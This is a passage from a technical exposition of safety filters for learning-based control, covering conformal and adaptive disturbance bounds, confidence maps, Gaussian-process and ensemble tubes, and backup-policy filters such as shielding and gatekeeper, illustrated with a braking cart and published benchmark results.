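The guarantee requires the new residual to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent residuals from one distribution satisfy this. The 1% is then an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 99 residuals, the chance of collecting a set whose true miss rate exceeds 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. With 299 residuals, the rule selects the third largest, and the chance is about 42%. Using the largest instead would reduce it to 5%.

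The guarantee also covers only one state variable at one step, so the chances of a miss add up over a plan, as they do for probabilistic state estimates. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) instead limits the probability of any violation over the whole run. It starts each plan from the previous plan's predicted state, so an unusually large disturbance can't make the optimisation infeasible, but it can still cause a violation.

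### When the guarantee concerns an average

Shi and Jones guarantee a limit on the share of time steps at which the state violates its constraints, and this guarantee doesn't rely on conformal coverage. Their controller enlarges the disturbance set after a violation and shrinks it after a safe step. When that share comes too close to the limit, the controller requires the next state to be safe for every disturbance in the conservative set W.

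One version keeps the running average below the target at all times, while the other guarantees this only in the long run. In a simulation of 1,000 steps with a target of 10%, they compared both with robust MPC:

| Controller | Cost relative to a linear-quadratic regulator | Final average violation | Highest running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MPC | 12.46 | 0% | 0% |
| Limit at all times | 2.79 | 9.3% | 9.5% |
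| Limit in the long run | 2.46 | 10.3% | 25.0% |

When the target was zero, both adaptive versions had a cost of 12.89, slightly higher than that of robust MPC. Their lower cost with nonzero targets therefore came from being allowed to violate the constraints.

The bounds also held in 30 trials with a wrong model. Shi and Jones set the conservative box to 1.5 times the largest calibration residual, a factor with no general justification, and checked afterwards that the box had contained every disturbance.

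An average limit makes sense for building temperature, where a European standard permits discomfort 5% of the time. For the cart, a limit of 9.3% would mean 93 seconds beyond the wall in a 1,000-second run. The phrase "guaranteed bound on violations" can leave this difference unclear, so a designer should check whether the guarantee covers every step, a whole run with some probability, or only a long-run average.

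### Changing the bound while the filter runs

Recursive feasibility survives a smaller bound W′ if four conditions hold:

- W′ lies inside the old W and still contains all future disturbances.
- The gain K stays the same.
- The new terminal set contains the old one and meets the terminal conditions for W′.
- The plan still starts at the measured state.

The proof needs only a small addition. Since W′ lies inside W, each error set E′_i lies inside E_i. The repaired plan leaves room for E_i at step i, so it also leaves room for E′_i, and its final state lies in the new terminal set. The disturbance that has just occurred needs to lie only in the old W. Keeping the old terminal set always works, because a set that is valid for W is also valid for W′.

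Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) prove a corresponding result for a safety filter with uncertain parameters in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*. Their tube covers every parameter in the current set Θ_k, and the filter replaces that set only with one of its subsets, so the set of states from which the filter has a plan never shrinks. An individual optimisation may still fail because the terminal set need not be invariant, so the filter needs a fallback. They illustrate the approach with examples of up to 16 state variables.

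A new gain can make the optimisation infeasible even when the bound stays the same. At 5 m and 3 m/s with |w| ≤ 0.10, the cart has a feasible plan with K = (−0.75, −1.125) but none with K = (−1, −1.5). *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) states that, in general, the new optimisation is not guaranteed in advance to have a solution after the gain, terminal set and tube shape are recomputed. Its algorithm includes a backup branch for this case. *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025) reports a recursive feasibility proof for linear systems in which the tube and the feedback change together, so a controller designed for such changes can remain feasible.

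A fixed-width tube can also cause difficulty, because the old plan may start anywhere within Ω of the measured state. After a large but permitted gust, the difference between the plan's initial state and the measured state may not fit inside a smaller Ω′. The filter should then keep the old tube until the error has decayed.

The constraints that the optimiser imposes must also be nested. Lei and colleagues prove feasibility using nested boxes, but their final constraints replace each box with a ball around a new centre, and these balls need not be nested even if the boxes are. A practical safeguard is to solve the new problem in the background and switch only if it has a solution, as long as the old bound remains credible.

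Raising the bound is harder, because the old plan may lack the extra margin. With a bound of 0.05, the cart at 4 m and 3 m/s applies −0.60, and a gust of 0.10 then takes it to 6.75 m and 2.5 m/s. The residual shows that 0.05 was too small, but raising the bound to 0.10 leaves the filter without a plan, and no controller can guarantee safety from that state. The filter then needs the recovery methods described earlier. If it had used 0.10 from the start, it would have braked at −0.77 and still had a plan after the same gust.

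Gao and colleagues learn disturbance sets that can only grow, so the MPC problem may become infeasible whenever a disturbance falls outside the current set. If the problem is feasible at one step, they guarantee that it is feasible at the next with probability at least 1 − ε, at confidence 1 − δ. If the learned set already contains the true disturbance set, the problem stays feasible at every later step.

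### Misleading data

Residuals from a gentle policy may not include errors that appear only when the filter intervenes. Suppose the cart's motor delivers 90% of the requested acceleration, so the residual is −0.1u. A test policy that never requests more than 0.3 produces residuals of at most 0.03, however much data we collect. With this bound, the filter returns −0.87 at 5 m and 3 m/s. But the motor brakes too weakly, and the cart ends up 25 cm past the wall even if the filter requests full braking from the next second on.

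Set-membership estimation handles this example better if the disturbance set W is correct. With |w| ≤ 0.05, data from actions of up to 0.3 determine the gain only to within about ±0.17, so the set of possible gains stays wide. A bound based on the residuals alone would look precise despite this uncertainty.

A learning agent creates the same problem with every policy update, and it may learn to favour actions for which the model is least accurate. The probabilities from conformal calibration or the scaled set then no longer apply, as with conformal bounds on the estimation error. Designers can reduce the risk by collecting residuals during full braking, at top speed and with the heaviest load, somewhere a violation does no harm.

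Slow changes such as brake wear make past data less representative of the current system. A disturbance set that only grows adapts to the wear only after a disturbance falls outside it, and it stays large after a repair. A parameter set that only shrinks may eventually exclude the true value. If the designer knows how much a parameter can change per step, widening the set by that amount at each step keeps the true value inside. The sets are then no longer nested, so the designer has to establish feasibility separately.

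During operation, a single valid residual outside the bound disproves a bound meant to hold always, as the gust of +0.3 did earlier. If the intended miss rate is 1%, an occasional excess is normal, but five or more in 100 steps would occur by chance in only about one of 300 such periods. At that point, the designer should return to the conservative bound if the filter can still find a plan under it, and otherwise stop the machine as safely as possible and recalibrate.

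## Using a learned model whose error varies

A learned model is usually accurate where the machine has often operated and inaccurate elsewhere, so a single disturbance bound must cover the worst region. Suppose all the cart's data come from speeds up to 2 m/s. The model's error there is at most 0.02 m/s², but at higher speeds, where nobody has measured the air resistance, it could reach 0.3. With a single bound of 0.3 and K = (−1, −1.5), the correction reserves up to 0.9 of the motor's range. A filter with N = 6 and the resting states as its terminal set then brakes at −0.7 when the cart is moving at 1.5 m/s, even a kilometre from the wall, because a milder action would leave too little braking to bring the cart to rest by the end of the plan.

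A filter that uses the bound of 0.02 and keeps the cart below 2 m/s is far less restrictive. At 1.5 m/s it reduces a proposed +1 to +0.48, which gives a planned speed of 1.98 m/s and leaves room for the disturbance. As the cart gathers data near 2 m/s, the filter can allow higher speeds.

The model error in this example includes two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is noise in the machine or its surroundings, such as gusts, and more data does not reduce it. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the system, such as its air resistance at 4 m/s, and a few runs at that speed would remove most of it. A filter needs permanent margins for noise, but it can handle epistemic uncertainty by keeping the system near states where data has been collected until the model improves.

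### The confidence map

Wabersich and Zeilinger build this into the optimisation with a *confidence map*, which assigns a set M(x, u) of possible model errors to every state x and action u. The designer also chooses a set Ē of errors that the tightened constraints can absorb. The filter then adds one constraint for each planned step:

```
M(x_i, u_i) ⊆ Ē_i        i = 0, …, N−1
```

The optimiser evaluates the map only along the plans it considers, so nobody has to compute the region where the model is accurate. This helps during learning because that region changes with every model update.

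The set Ē_i shrinks along the plan. If Ē contains the errors with a(e) ≤ 1, then Ē_i contains those with a(e) ≤ 1 − ε_i, the same tightening as for the states and actions. The reason is that a repaired plan passes through slightly different states, where the map may give larger errors. The map must therefore change gradually. If L_M limits how fast a(e) can grow over the map's sets as the state and action change, the largest tolerable error ê must also satisfy

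```
ê ≤ √(c_l/c_u) · ε / ( L_M (1 + π_max) )
```

For the pendulum, Wabersich and Zeilinger fitted nine polynomial terms by Bayesian regression, which gives standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ for the two predicted state variables. Their map gave a box with half-widths σ₁ and σ₂, and the constraint became σ₁ + σ₂ ≤ 0.02. The first data covered only the region around the hanging position, and they updated the model after every episode.

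### Why the map must be right at all times at once

The safety theorem assumes that, with probability at least p, the map contains the true error at every step of the run. For every tightening ε there is then some ê above zero with the following property. If Ē contains no error larger than ê and the optimisation has a solution at the first step, the machine satisfies all its constraints at all times with probability at least p. The proof splits this probability into two factors:

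```
P(always safe) ≥ P(always safe | map always right) · P(map always right)
               ≥ 1 · p
```

The first factor is 1 because, once the map is right throughout, the usual tube argument applies without any randomness.

As with state estimates, a 99% guarantee that the map is right at each step separately is much weaker than a guarantee over all steps together. If the misses are independent, the map has only a 0.4% chance of being right at every step of eight 70-step pendulum episodes. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) bound the long-run rate at which their filter's uncertainty estimate is wrong, which they call a soft guarantee.

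Wabersich and Zeilinger avoid this accumulation by assuming that the machine is deterministic with fixed but unknown parameters θ. Data give a region that contains the true parameters with probability p, and the map collects the errors that parameters in this region could cause:

```
M(x, u) = { f(x, u; θ) − f(x, u; θ̄)  :  θ in the region }
```

Here θ̄ is the estimate used for planning. If the region contains the true θ, the map is right for every state, action and time. This handles uncertainty about θ but not noise, such as gusts, which changes at every step. Each model update also creates a new region that could miss the true parameters. With eight regions at 99% confidence each, the probability that at least one misses them could be up to 8%.

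The pendulum demonstration did not meet this standard. One standard deviation covers only 68% of a Gaussian belief about one variable. The pendulum's equation also contains a sine, which no fifth-degree polynomial reproduces exactly, so no parameter values are correct. The swing-up without violations shows that the constraint can work in practice, but it doesn't support any particular value of p.

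### Gaussian processes

Gaussian-process regression predicts by comparing a new input with all stored data, using a similarity function called a kernel. It also returns a standard deviation σ that grows with distance from the data, which serves as a confidence map. For example, if the designer takes one noise-free measurement of the cart's air resistance, at 2 m/s, and uses a common kernel (the squared exponential) with a length scale of 1 m/s, σ is zero at 2 m/s. It rises to 47% of its pre-measurement value at 2.5 m/s, 80% at 3 m/s and 99% at 4 m/s.

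Wabersich and Zeilinger point to a theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) that turns σ into an error bound. For one state variable, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

```
|true value − prediction| ≤ β_n σ_n(x, u)      for all x, u and n

β_n = B + R √( 2(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )
```

where n is the number of data points, R the size of the noise, and γ_n the most information that n points could provide. The bound holds for all states and all amounts of data at once, as the safety theorem requires. However, B is a limit on how complicated the true function can be, measured by a norm that belongs to the kernel, and the designer has to know it beforehand. Data cannot confirm B, since the function might have a sharp bump between two measurements.

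*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses a Gaussian process to plan several steps ahead and correct potentially unsafe actions. The method starts from data collected by a safe controller and encloses the predicted states in ellipsoids. Wabersich and Zeilinger criticise methods of this kind for often relying on Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function can amplify a difference between two inputs. Error bounds calculated from these constants apply the greatest possible amplification at every step. With a constant of 1.5, the bound on an initial error grows almost 58-fold in ten steps, even if the real machine never amplifies errors that much.

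Exact Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulate, because they compare every pair of data points. One of the drone experiments below starts with 65,536 data points. The comparison matrix would have 4.3 billion entries and fill 34 GB. Evaluating σ once would take billions of multiplications, and the optimiser needs σ at every planned step in every iteration. Approximations that keep fewer points are faster, but the theorem doesn't automatically apply to them.

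### One tube for each neural network

Neural networks handle large data sets better. A single network can learn to predict the noise level along with the next state, but its noise estimate does not reliably show when it is predicting in a region without data. Training an ensemble of several networks addresses this, because their predictions tend to agree near the data and diverge elsewhere.

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses five networks and builds one ellipsoidal tube for each. The filter accepts an action only if a single plan keeps all five tubes within the constraints and ends with them all in the terminal set. That set starts as the region of initial states, where a simple controller is known to be safe. It grows into the convex hull of the states from which the filter has found a plan, with a delay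 of several training epochs so that new model errors do not immediately enlarge it.

In simulation, with five random seeds per task, they report significantly fewer violations than other safe reinforcement learning methods. Adding a rough physical model whose parameters were 20% wrong cut violations by about another factor of ten, and eliminated them on the pendulum. This suggests that the networks' errors caused many of the remaining violations. The share of steps in which the optimisation had no solution was usually at most 2%, but it reached about 39% in the worst case, on a two-joint arm.

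The safety argument depends on the assumption that the tubes together capture the real trajectory. Gronauer and colleagues call this assumption very strong, because a network is a good approximation only where data exist. Requiring all five tubes to be safe gives some protection if one network is wrong, but none against an error that all five networks share.

### How a planner exploits model error

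Planning makes model errors more dangerous than the average prediction error indicates. Suppose each unsafe plan has a 1% chance of looking safe in the model. If the optimiser can choose among 500 unsafe plans with independent errors, the chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The optimiser searches for plans that satisfy the constraints in the model, so it tends to find unsafe plans that the model wrongly predicts are safe.

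In the cart example, networks trained on speeds up to 3 m/s might wrongly predict twice the real braking strength at higher speeds. Starting at 1.5 m with a speed of 5 m/s, the predicted cart slows to 3 m/s in one second, reaching 5.5 m, and then stops exactly at the wall. The real cart needs 12.5 m to stop, which would take it to 14 m, past the wall. An agent rewarded for speed has an incentive to enter such states. In the ensemble methods described here, the agent also learns from trajectories simulated by the same networks, so one error can lead the agent to propose an unsafe action and the filter to approve it.

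Filters that predict from camera images have the same weakness. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that such filters can confidently classify a risky situation as safe if it differs from the training data. Their remedy also uses uncertainty to keep the robot close to familiar situations, and they report tests on a Franka robot arm in simulation and on hardware.

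### Measuring certainty by disagreement

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, add an explicit constraint against this kind of exploitation. Their filter, UPSi, assumes that the machine follows

```
x⁺ = μ(x, u) + L(x, u) w,      ‖w‖² ≤ c
```

where μ is the average behaviour and L scales the noise, which may vary with the state and action. Each of E networks predicts a mean μ_e and a diagonal noise variance Σ_e. The filter combines them as follows:

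```
noise variance:   Σ̄ = ( (1/E) Σ_e-sum of Σ_e⁻¹ )⁻¹
mean:             μ̄ = Σ̄ · (1/E) sum over e of Σ_e⁻¹ μ_e
disagreement:     D = (1/E) sum over e of (μ_e − μ̄)(μ_e − μ̄)ᵀ
certainty:        g = trace( Σ̄ (Σ̄ + D)⁻¹ ) / n_x
```

The combined mean gives more weight to networks that predict less noise. The certainty g is the share of the total variance that comes from noise, averaged over the n_x state variables. It is 1 if the networks agree perfectly and approaches 0 when nearly all the variance comes from their disagreement. The filter allows only plans whose states and actions all satisfy g ≥ ξ, where the designer picks the threshold ξ.

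For example, suppose all five networks predict noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. If their speed predictions are 1.98, 1.99, 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 m/s, the certainty is 0.0025/0.0027 = 0.93. If they are 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 m/s, the certainty is 0.11. Only the first set of predictions meets a threshold of 0.9. For one state variable, predictions meet this threshold if their standard deviation across the networks is at most a third of the noise's standard deviation.

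Because the certainty constraint averages over state variables, it can miss low certainty about one of them. A drone with 12 state variables meets the threshold ξ = 0.9 even if the networks' certainty about one variable is almost zero, as long as the other eleven average about 0.98. If that one variable is the roll angle and a safety constraint limits roll, the certainty constraint offers little protection. A designer could instead require a minimum certainty for each variable, but the filter would then intervene more often.

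### Tubes with a linearisation term

Around the planned states z_i, the filter builds ellipsoids with shape matrices P_i, starting from P₀ = 0. With F = A + BK, where A and B are the average derivatives of the networks' means, each step is

```
z_(i+1) = μ̄(z_i, u_i)
Q_(i+1) = (1 + 1/β) F P_i Fᵀ + (1 + β) c Σ̄
P_(i+1) = (1 + 1/τ) Q_(i+1) + (1 + τ) e_max² I
```

The second line adds the new noise to the old uncertainty. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the formula gives a slightly larger one, and β makes it as small as possible in total variance. The third line does the same, with τ, for the error from replacing the curved dynamics by a straight-line approximation:

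```
e_max = (ℓ_μ/2) (r + r_K)²  +  ℓ_L √c √(r² + r_K²)
```

Here r is the longest half-axis of the ellipsoid, r_K is the largest correction K can apply within it, ℓ_μ bounds how fast the derivatives of μ change, and ℓ_L bounds how fast the noise scale changes.

The squared term makes long plans difficult, because a wide tube causes a larger linearisation error, which widens the tube further. For one state variable with F = 1, no feedback, noise of at most 0.1 at each step and ℓ_μ = 1, the tube's half-width is 0.69 after five steps and 8.3 after nine. Without the linearisation term, it would be 0.5 and 0.9. Feedback that shrinks errors at each step slows this growth.

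Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the real machine can reach, provided the networks have no bias and never underestimate the noise where g ≥ ξ, and the dynamics are smooth enough. To keep the whole tube in the trusted region, the planned state and action also need a margin. If certainty changes by at most ℓ_G per unit of distance, a sufficient condition is

```
g(z_i, u_i) ≥ ξ + ℓ_G √(r² + r_K²)
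```

(The paper's supplement instead requires a ball of radius ℓ_G √(r² + r_K²) around the planned state and action to lie in the trusted region. This is sufficient if ℓ_G is at least 1, but for smaller values the ball may not cover the tube.)

Recursive feasibility needs more assumptions. One is that replanning after a step never produces a wider tube than the old plan had at the same moment. This assumption can fail if the new plan passes through states with more noise, so a designer would have to check it for each machine.

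### A terminal set that grows with experience

The terminal set starts as a region where a known controller κ keeps the machine safe. In the theory, it grows after each episode to include all the tubes of successful plans, which extends the enlargement described earlier for linear models. This is valid only if every model update leaves the trusted region at least as large as before and never raises the noise estimates there, and retraining a neural network doesn't guarantee either condition.

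A union of thousands of ellipsoids is awkward to optimise over, so the implementation approximates it. It stores starting states from which the filter found a plan with little slack, discards those close to the end of a cut-off episode, removes outliers, and fits a polytope or an ellipsoid to the rest. For nonlinear systems, the fitted set can include unsafe states that lie between safe ones, such as a position inside an obstacle when a car is safe on either side of it. Frauenknecht and colleagues note that users must check by hand whether the set is conservative enough.

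Errors can also build on one another. If an unsafe state is certified as safe because the model is wrong, later plans may end there and be used to certify further states. The delay that Gronauer and colleagues use gives the model time to improve first. In their pendulum tests, a longer delay reduced violations but also reduced reward.

### The tube check and the three benchmarks

Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the tube on Cartpole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained five networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons, on 30,000 rollouts and simulated one plan 100,000 times with random noise. All trajectories stayed inside the tube, and a tube computed without the linearisation term still contained the vast majority of them.

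No escapes in 100,000 runs puts the escape probability below 0.003% at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to one starting state and one plan with zero nominal actions, with the maximum noise size and the smoothness constants known. The noise level varied with the pole's angle, but only by about 7% between upright and the 24-degree limit, so the test gives little evidence about strongly varying noise.

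They then ran a simplified filter with a learning agent on three tasks: a pendulum swing-up, Cartpole with a goal 1 m to the side, and a drone that climbs from 0.5 m to 1 m while keeping roll and pitch within 10 degrees. The agent used model-based policy optimisation, which trains a policy largely on short simulated trajectories from the ensemble. With eight random seeds per method, its returns were comparable to those of unfiltered agents. Violations were consistently lower than with the filter of Gronauer and colleagues, especially on Cartpole and the drone. Frauenknecht and colleagues show returns and violations as curves without totals, but they give numbers for how the filters operated:

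| Task | Filter | Steps without a solution in training | Actions altered in evaluation | Time per optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | UPSi | 0.04% | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Pendulum | Gronauer and colleagues | 0.56% | 0–50% | 0.25–0.96 s |
| Cartpole | UPSi | 0.75% | 46–96% | 0.27–1.68 s |
| Cartpole | Gronauer and colleagues | 7.15% | 0–80% | 0.41–9.05 s |
| Drone | UPSi | 0.42% | 81–100% | 10.0–25.8 s |
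| Drone | Gronauer and colleagues | 0.65% | 0–39% | 4.7–37.2 s |

UPSi found plans more often than the older filter and intervened more often. Frauenknecht and colleagues think the older filter did worse because nothing stops it from exploiting model errors. That is plausible, but the filters also differ in their tubes, solvers and tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the certainty constraint. On the drone, UPSi altered at least 81% of actions, so some of the safety may come from a more restrictive filter, though the alterations could be tiny.

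The filter is currently too slow for use on a real drone. At 50 decisions per second, it would have 20 ms per step, so even its fastest average of 10 s is 500 times too long. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) also avoid uncertain regions, but they learn the filter along with the policy.

### The gap between the theorem and the tested filter

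Frauenknecht and colleagues state that their simplifications break the formal guarantees. The differences are substantial:

| | Theory | Filter in the three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback along the plan | K corrects deviations | none, K = 0 |
| Accumulation of noise | adds worst cases | adds variances |
| Linearisation error | included as e_max | set to zero |
| Certainty constraint | covers the whole tube | covers only the planned states and actions |
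| Noise limit c | contains all noise | chosen from a probability level |
| Constraints | hard | softened, with high penalties |
| Terminal set | union of certified tubes | polytope or ellipsoid fitted to stored states |

Adding variances makes the tube much narrower. With one state variable, F = 1 and constant noise, the half-width grows with the square root of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it. After 15 steps, the tested tube would be 3.9 times narrower than the theoretical one, even before counting the linearisation term. Adding variances is reasonable for independent noise but not for a steady disturbance such as a slope.

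The published probability levels are 70% for the pendulum, 95% for Cartpole and 40% for the drone. The drone's 40% is the chance that all 12 state variables lie in the ellipsoid together, but the margin for a single limit, such as the maximum roll angle, is √c = 3.2 standard deviations, which covers 99.9% of a Gaussian prediction. The pendulum has the thinnest margin, 1.55 standard deviations, which covers 94%. A plan that used this margin fully would have a 6% chance of exceeding the limit at that step, even with a perfect model.

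If the optimisation fails, the filter replays its last plan. With K = 0, the replay lacks the feedback correction that kept the cart from going through the wall in the earlier example. Once the plan runs out, the filter provides no protection. It applies the agent's own action unchanged, because κ may not be safe in the enlarged terminal set.

### Testing for bias and underestimated noise

Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that a suitable initial variance can prevent the networks from underestimating noise, and that bias is usually negligible if the networks are large enough. They cite an earlier paper, *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025), for validation. Both assumptions need checking on each new machine.

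Networks of this kind are normally trained by maximum likelihood, which fits the predicted variance to the average squared error and so estimates the noise rather than giving an upper bound. With 50 Gaussian errors around a known mean, the estimated variance is below the true variance slightly more than half the time. If the network also fits some of the noise in its training data, its errors on that data are smaller than on new data, and the predicted variance is too low. A high initial variance helps where data are scarce, but training then pulls the variance towards the fitted value.

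Bias is harder to detect because the certainty measure measures only disagreement between the networks. In the cart example, if all five networks predicted twice the true braking strength, they would agree perfectly and have a certainty of 1. Network size may also affect bias. The tube check used 64 neurons per layer, but the networks in the three tasks had only 16, even for the drone, which has 12 state variables.

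A small bias also accumulates faster than noise. Suppose the noise in the cart's acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s² and the model has a constant bias a third as large. After 15 steps without feedback, the bias shifts the position by 1.9 m, while the noise gives it a standard deviation of 1.7 m. The tested tube includes no separate margin for that shift.

Designers can look for both problems with data that the networks did not see in training. For each transition, they compute

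```
q = (x⁺ − μ̄)ᵀ Σ̄⁻¹ (x⁺ − μ̄)
```

If the assumptions hold, q never exceeds c in the trusted region. The average residual should also be close to zero in each part of that region. An overall average is not enough, because positive errors at low speed can cancel negative ones at high speed. Repeating the check over whole plans reveals biases too small to notice in one step. As with a uniform bound, the test data should include the filter's own interventions, especially those where the certainty is only just above ξ.

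## Replacing the online optimisation with a fixed backup policy or a learned filter

A predictive filter has to finish its optimisation before the next action is due, but with a nonlinear model it often can't, as the simulated drone showed. Solvers improve a plan in repeated passes, and even in an efficient solver the time per pass grows linearly with the plan's horizon N and up to cubically with the number of variables per step.

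Mamedov, Reiter and colleagues, in *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots*, measured how model size affected solve time for a simulated arm with two flexible links. They modelled each link as a chain of rigid segments. Going from two segments to three raised the number of state variables from 14 to 18 and the average solve time by a factor of 1.65. With five segments and 26 variables, the factor was 2.95, so solve time grew roughly with the square of the number of variables. With ten segments, the solver took unacceptably long.

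Mamedov and colleagues gave the safety filter a simpler model than the controller's, with one segment per link, and a shorter horizon. A neural network trained to imitate the full controller proposes the actions. They report that the network and filter together ran more than eight times faster than the original controller. However, they chose the margins for noise and model error heuristically and softened the constraints, so their claim of guaranteed safety has no proof like those in the earlier sections.

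Average solve times also understate the problem. In 2023, Li and colleagues tested a robust nonlinear MPC method that optimises the plan and its feedback together, on a pendulum with only two state variables. Solves took 5.2 s on average and up to 42 s, but the time step was 0.05 s. The method was especially slow to recognise that a state had no safe plan. A filter is likely to meet such states when the agent pushes the machine towards its limits, which is also when a late answer is most dangerous.

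### Simulating one backup policy

A designer can avoid the online optimisation by choosing a *backup policy* in advance. This is a fixed rule, such as "brake", that brings the machine into the terminal safe set from some region around that set and then keeps it there. Checking the rule takes one simulation, whose run time is short and predictable.

The simplest filter of this kind is *model predictive shielding*, which Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, trace to Bastani (2021). At every step, it works as follows:

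1. Simulate the agent's policy for one step, then the backup policy for a fixed time.
2. If the simulated path satisfies all constraints and ends in the terminal set, let the agent act.
3. Otherwise, apply the backup policy.

When the check passes, it also shows that the backup policy can keep the system safe starting from the next state. The filter therefore always has a safe action, provided that the model is exact and the backup policy can keep the system safe from the starting state.

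The result depends heavily on the policy. Suppose there are no disturbances and the cart's backup policy brakes at only half strength. It then needs v² metres to stop, twice the distance of full braking. The table shows the applied action when the agent proposes +1:

| State | Shield, half-strength braking | Shield, full braking | Predictive filter, N = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m, 2 m/s | −0.5 | +1 | +1 |
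| 4 m, 2 m/s | −0.5 | −1 | +0.71 |
| 5 m, 3 m/s | −0.5, then hits the wall | −1 | −0.80 |

In the first row, accelerating would take the cart to 3.5 m at 3 m/s. An optimised plan stops it 4.5 m later, well before the wall, but half-strength braking needs 9 m, so the shield rejects a harmless action. In the third row, half-strength braking brings the cart to the wall after two seconds, still moving at 2 m/s. A shield running from a valid start would have prevented that state by limiting the cart to about 71% of the speed that full braking allows at the same distance from the wall.

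The second row shows a loss that even the best braking policy can't avoid. The shield can choose only the agent's action or the backup action, so it brakes at −1 even though +0.71 would have been safe.

### Searching for a later switch

Sometimes the agent's behaviour is safer than the backup policy. Suppose the cart is at 5 m and 3 m/s, and the agent is about to brake fully for three seconds, which would stop the cart at 9.5 m. The half-strength shield simulates one second of this braking and predicts that the cart will be at 7.5 m and 2 m/s, where its backup policy would need another 4 m to stop. It therefore rejects the agent's braking and substitutes weaker braking that ends in a collision.

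*gatekeeper*, by Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2023), varies when the backup policy takes over. It simulates the agent's policy for many durations, each followed by the backup policy, and picks the longest duration for which the whole path is safe. For this cart, switching after two seconds is safe, because half-strength braking from 9 m and 1 m/s stops the cart exactly at the wall. Switching after three seconds is also safe, so gatekeeper lets the agent brake.

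Gatekeeper must predict what the agent will do, whereas a shield needs only the agent's proposed action for the next step. The prediction is unreliable if the agent explores at random or if training changes its policy in the meantime. If the agent stops braking at 7.5 m, switching to the half-strength policy at that point is no longer safe, and only continuing the predicted braking is. A designer who uses gatekeeper with a learning agent should therefore store the simulated actions so that they can be replayed, as a predictive filter does with its backup plan.

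### Constraining the action continuously

A *backup control barrier function* makes smaller corrections. Let h(x) be the smallest safety margin along the simulated backup path from x, including the margin by which the path ends inside the terminal set. If h(x) is at least zero, the path stays safe and ends inside the terminal set. At each moment, a quadratic program finds the action closest to the agent's proposal that keeps h(x) from falling too fast.

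If the filter could adjust the cart's acceleration continuously, half-strength braking would give h = 10 − p − v², which changes at the rate −v − 2vu. Requiring this rate to be at least −αh, for some positive constant α, gives

```
u ≤ −0.5 + α (10 − p − v²) / (2v)
```

With α = 1 and a speed of 2 m/s, the limit is +0.75 at 1 m and 0 at 4 m, where the shield would have braked at −0.5. When h reaches zero, the limit is −0.5, the backup policy itself. The corrections are gentler than the shield's, but the safe set is still the one that half-strength braking allows.

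For most machines, nobody has a formula for h, so the filter simulates the backup path, computes how the path would shift if the present state changed, and imposes the condition at many sampled points along it. These extra calculations make the filter slower than a single simulation.

### Which filter leaves the agent alone more often

Kim and colleagues compare the three filters by the set of states in which each leaves the agent's action unchanged. With the same backup policy, gatekeeper's set always contains the shield's, because the shield tries only one switching time and gatekeeper tries that one along with others.

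The relation to backup barrier functions is weaker. If the barrier filter doesn't change the agent's action in a state or in any nearby state of its safe set, the agent can act for a short time without leaving that set. The backup policy is still safe afterwards, so gatekeeper also accepts the agent's action. This argument doesn't cover states on the edge of the region where the barrier filter is inactive. It also allows arbitrarily short switching times, whereas a real implementation tries only multiples of its time step and may miss such a switch. Both results assume an exact model without disturbances.

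Kim and colleagues then ran two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s crosses a hallway through which an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passes at 3 m/s. The backup policy drives the robot into a side pocket. In the second, a car with eight state variables follows a clear motorway lane, and the backup policy moves it to another lane. The figures are averages over five trials with random initial conditions:

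| Filter | Hallway: agent left alone | Hallway: time per step | Motorway: agent left alone | Motorway: time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | 10.3 ms | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 1.3 ms | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | 10.9 ms | 100% | 3.6 ms |
| gatekeeper, simulations in parallel | 87.5% | 1.3 ms | 100% | 3.0 ms |

Only gatekeeper reached the end of the hallway. The other two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. On the motorway, they changed lanes although the car's own lane was free. In this test, gatekeeper needed little computation time even without parallel simulations, because it tries the longest switching time first and stops at the first safe path.

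Both tasks suit gatekeeper because the backup manoeuvre branches off a path that is safe for some time. The "agent" was a conventional controller, which is easier to simulate ahead than a policy in training, and in the hallway a safe path could extend 22 seconds into the future. The percentages count how often a filter changed an action, not by how much, which puts the barrier filter at a disadvantage because its corrections are small. Panagou is an author of both gatekeeper and the review. The review includes no filter that optimises its plan, so it doesn't measure how much is lost by using a fixed backup policy in these tasks.

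### A learned policy with a separate proof

The backup policy can also be a neural network, which may find better escapes than a rule written by hand. Li and colleagues train one by dividing the largest robustly control-invariant set into two parts. The first is the terminal safe set, which the designer already has. The second contains the states from which the machine can reach the terminal set without a violation, whatever the disturbance. Let h(x) be positive outside the legal states and l(x) positive outside the terminal set. The second part is then described by a value function that satisfies

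```
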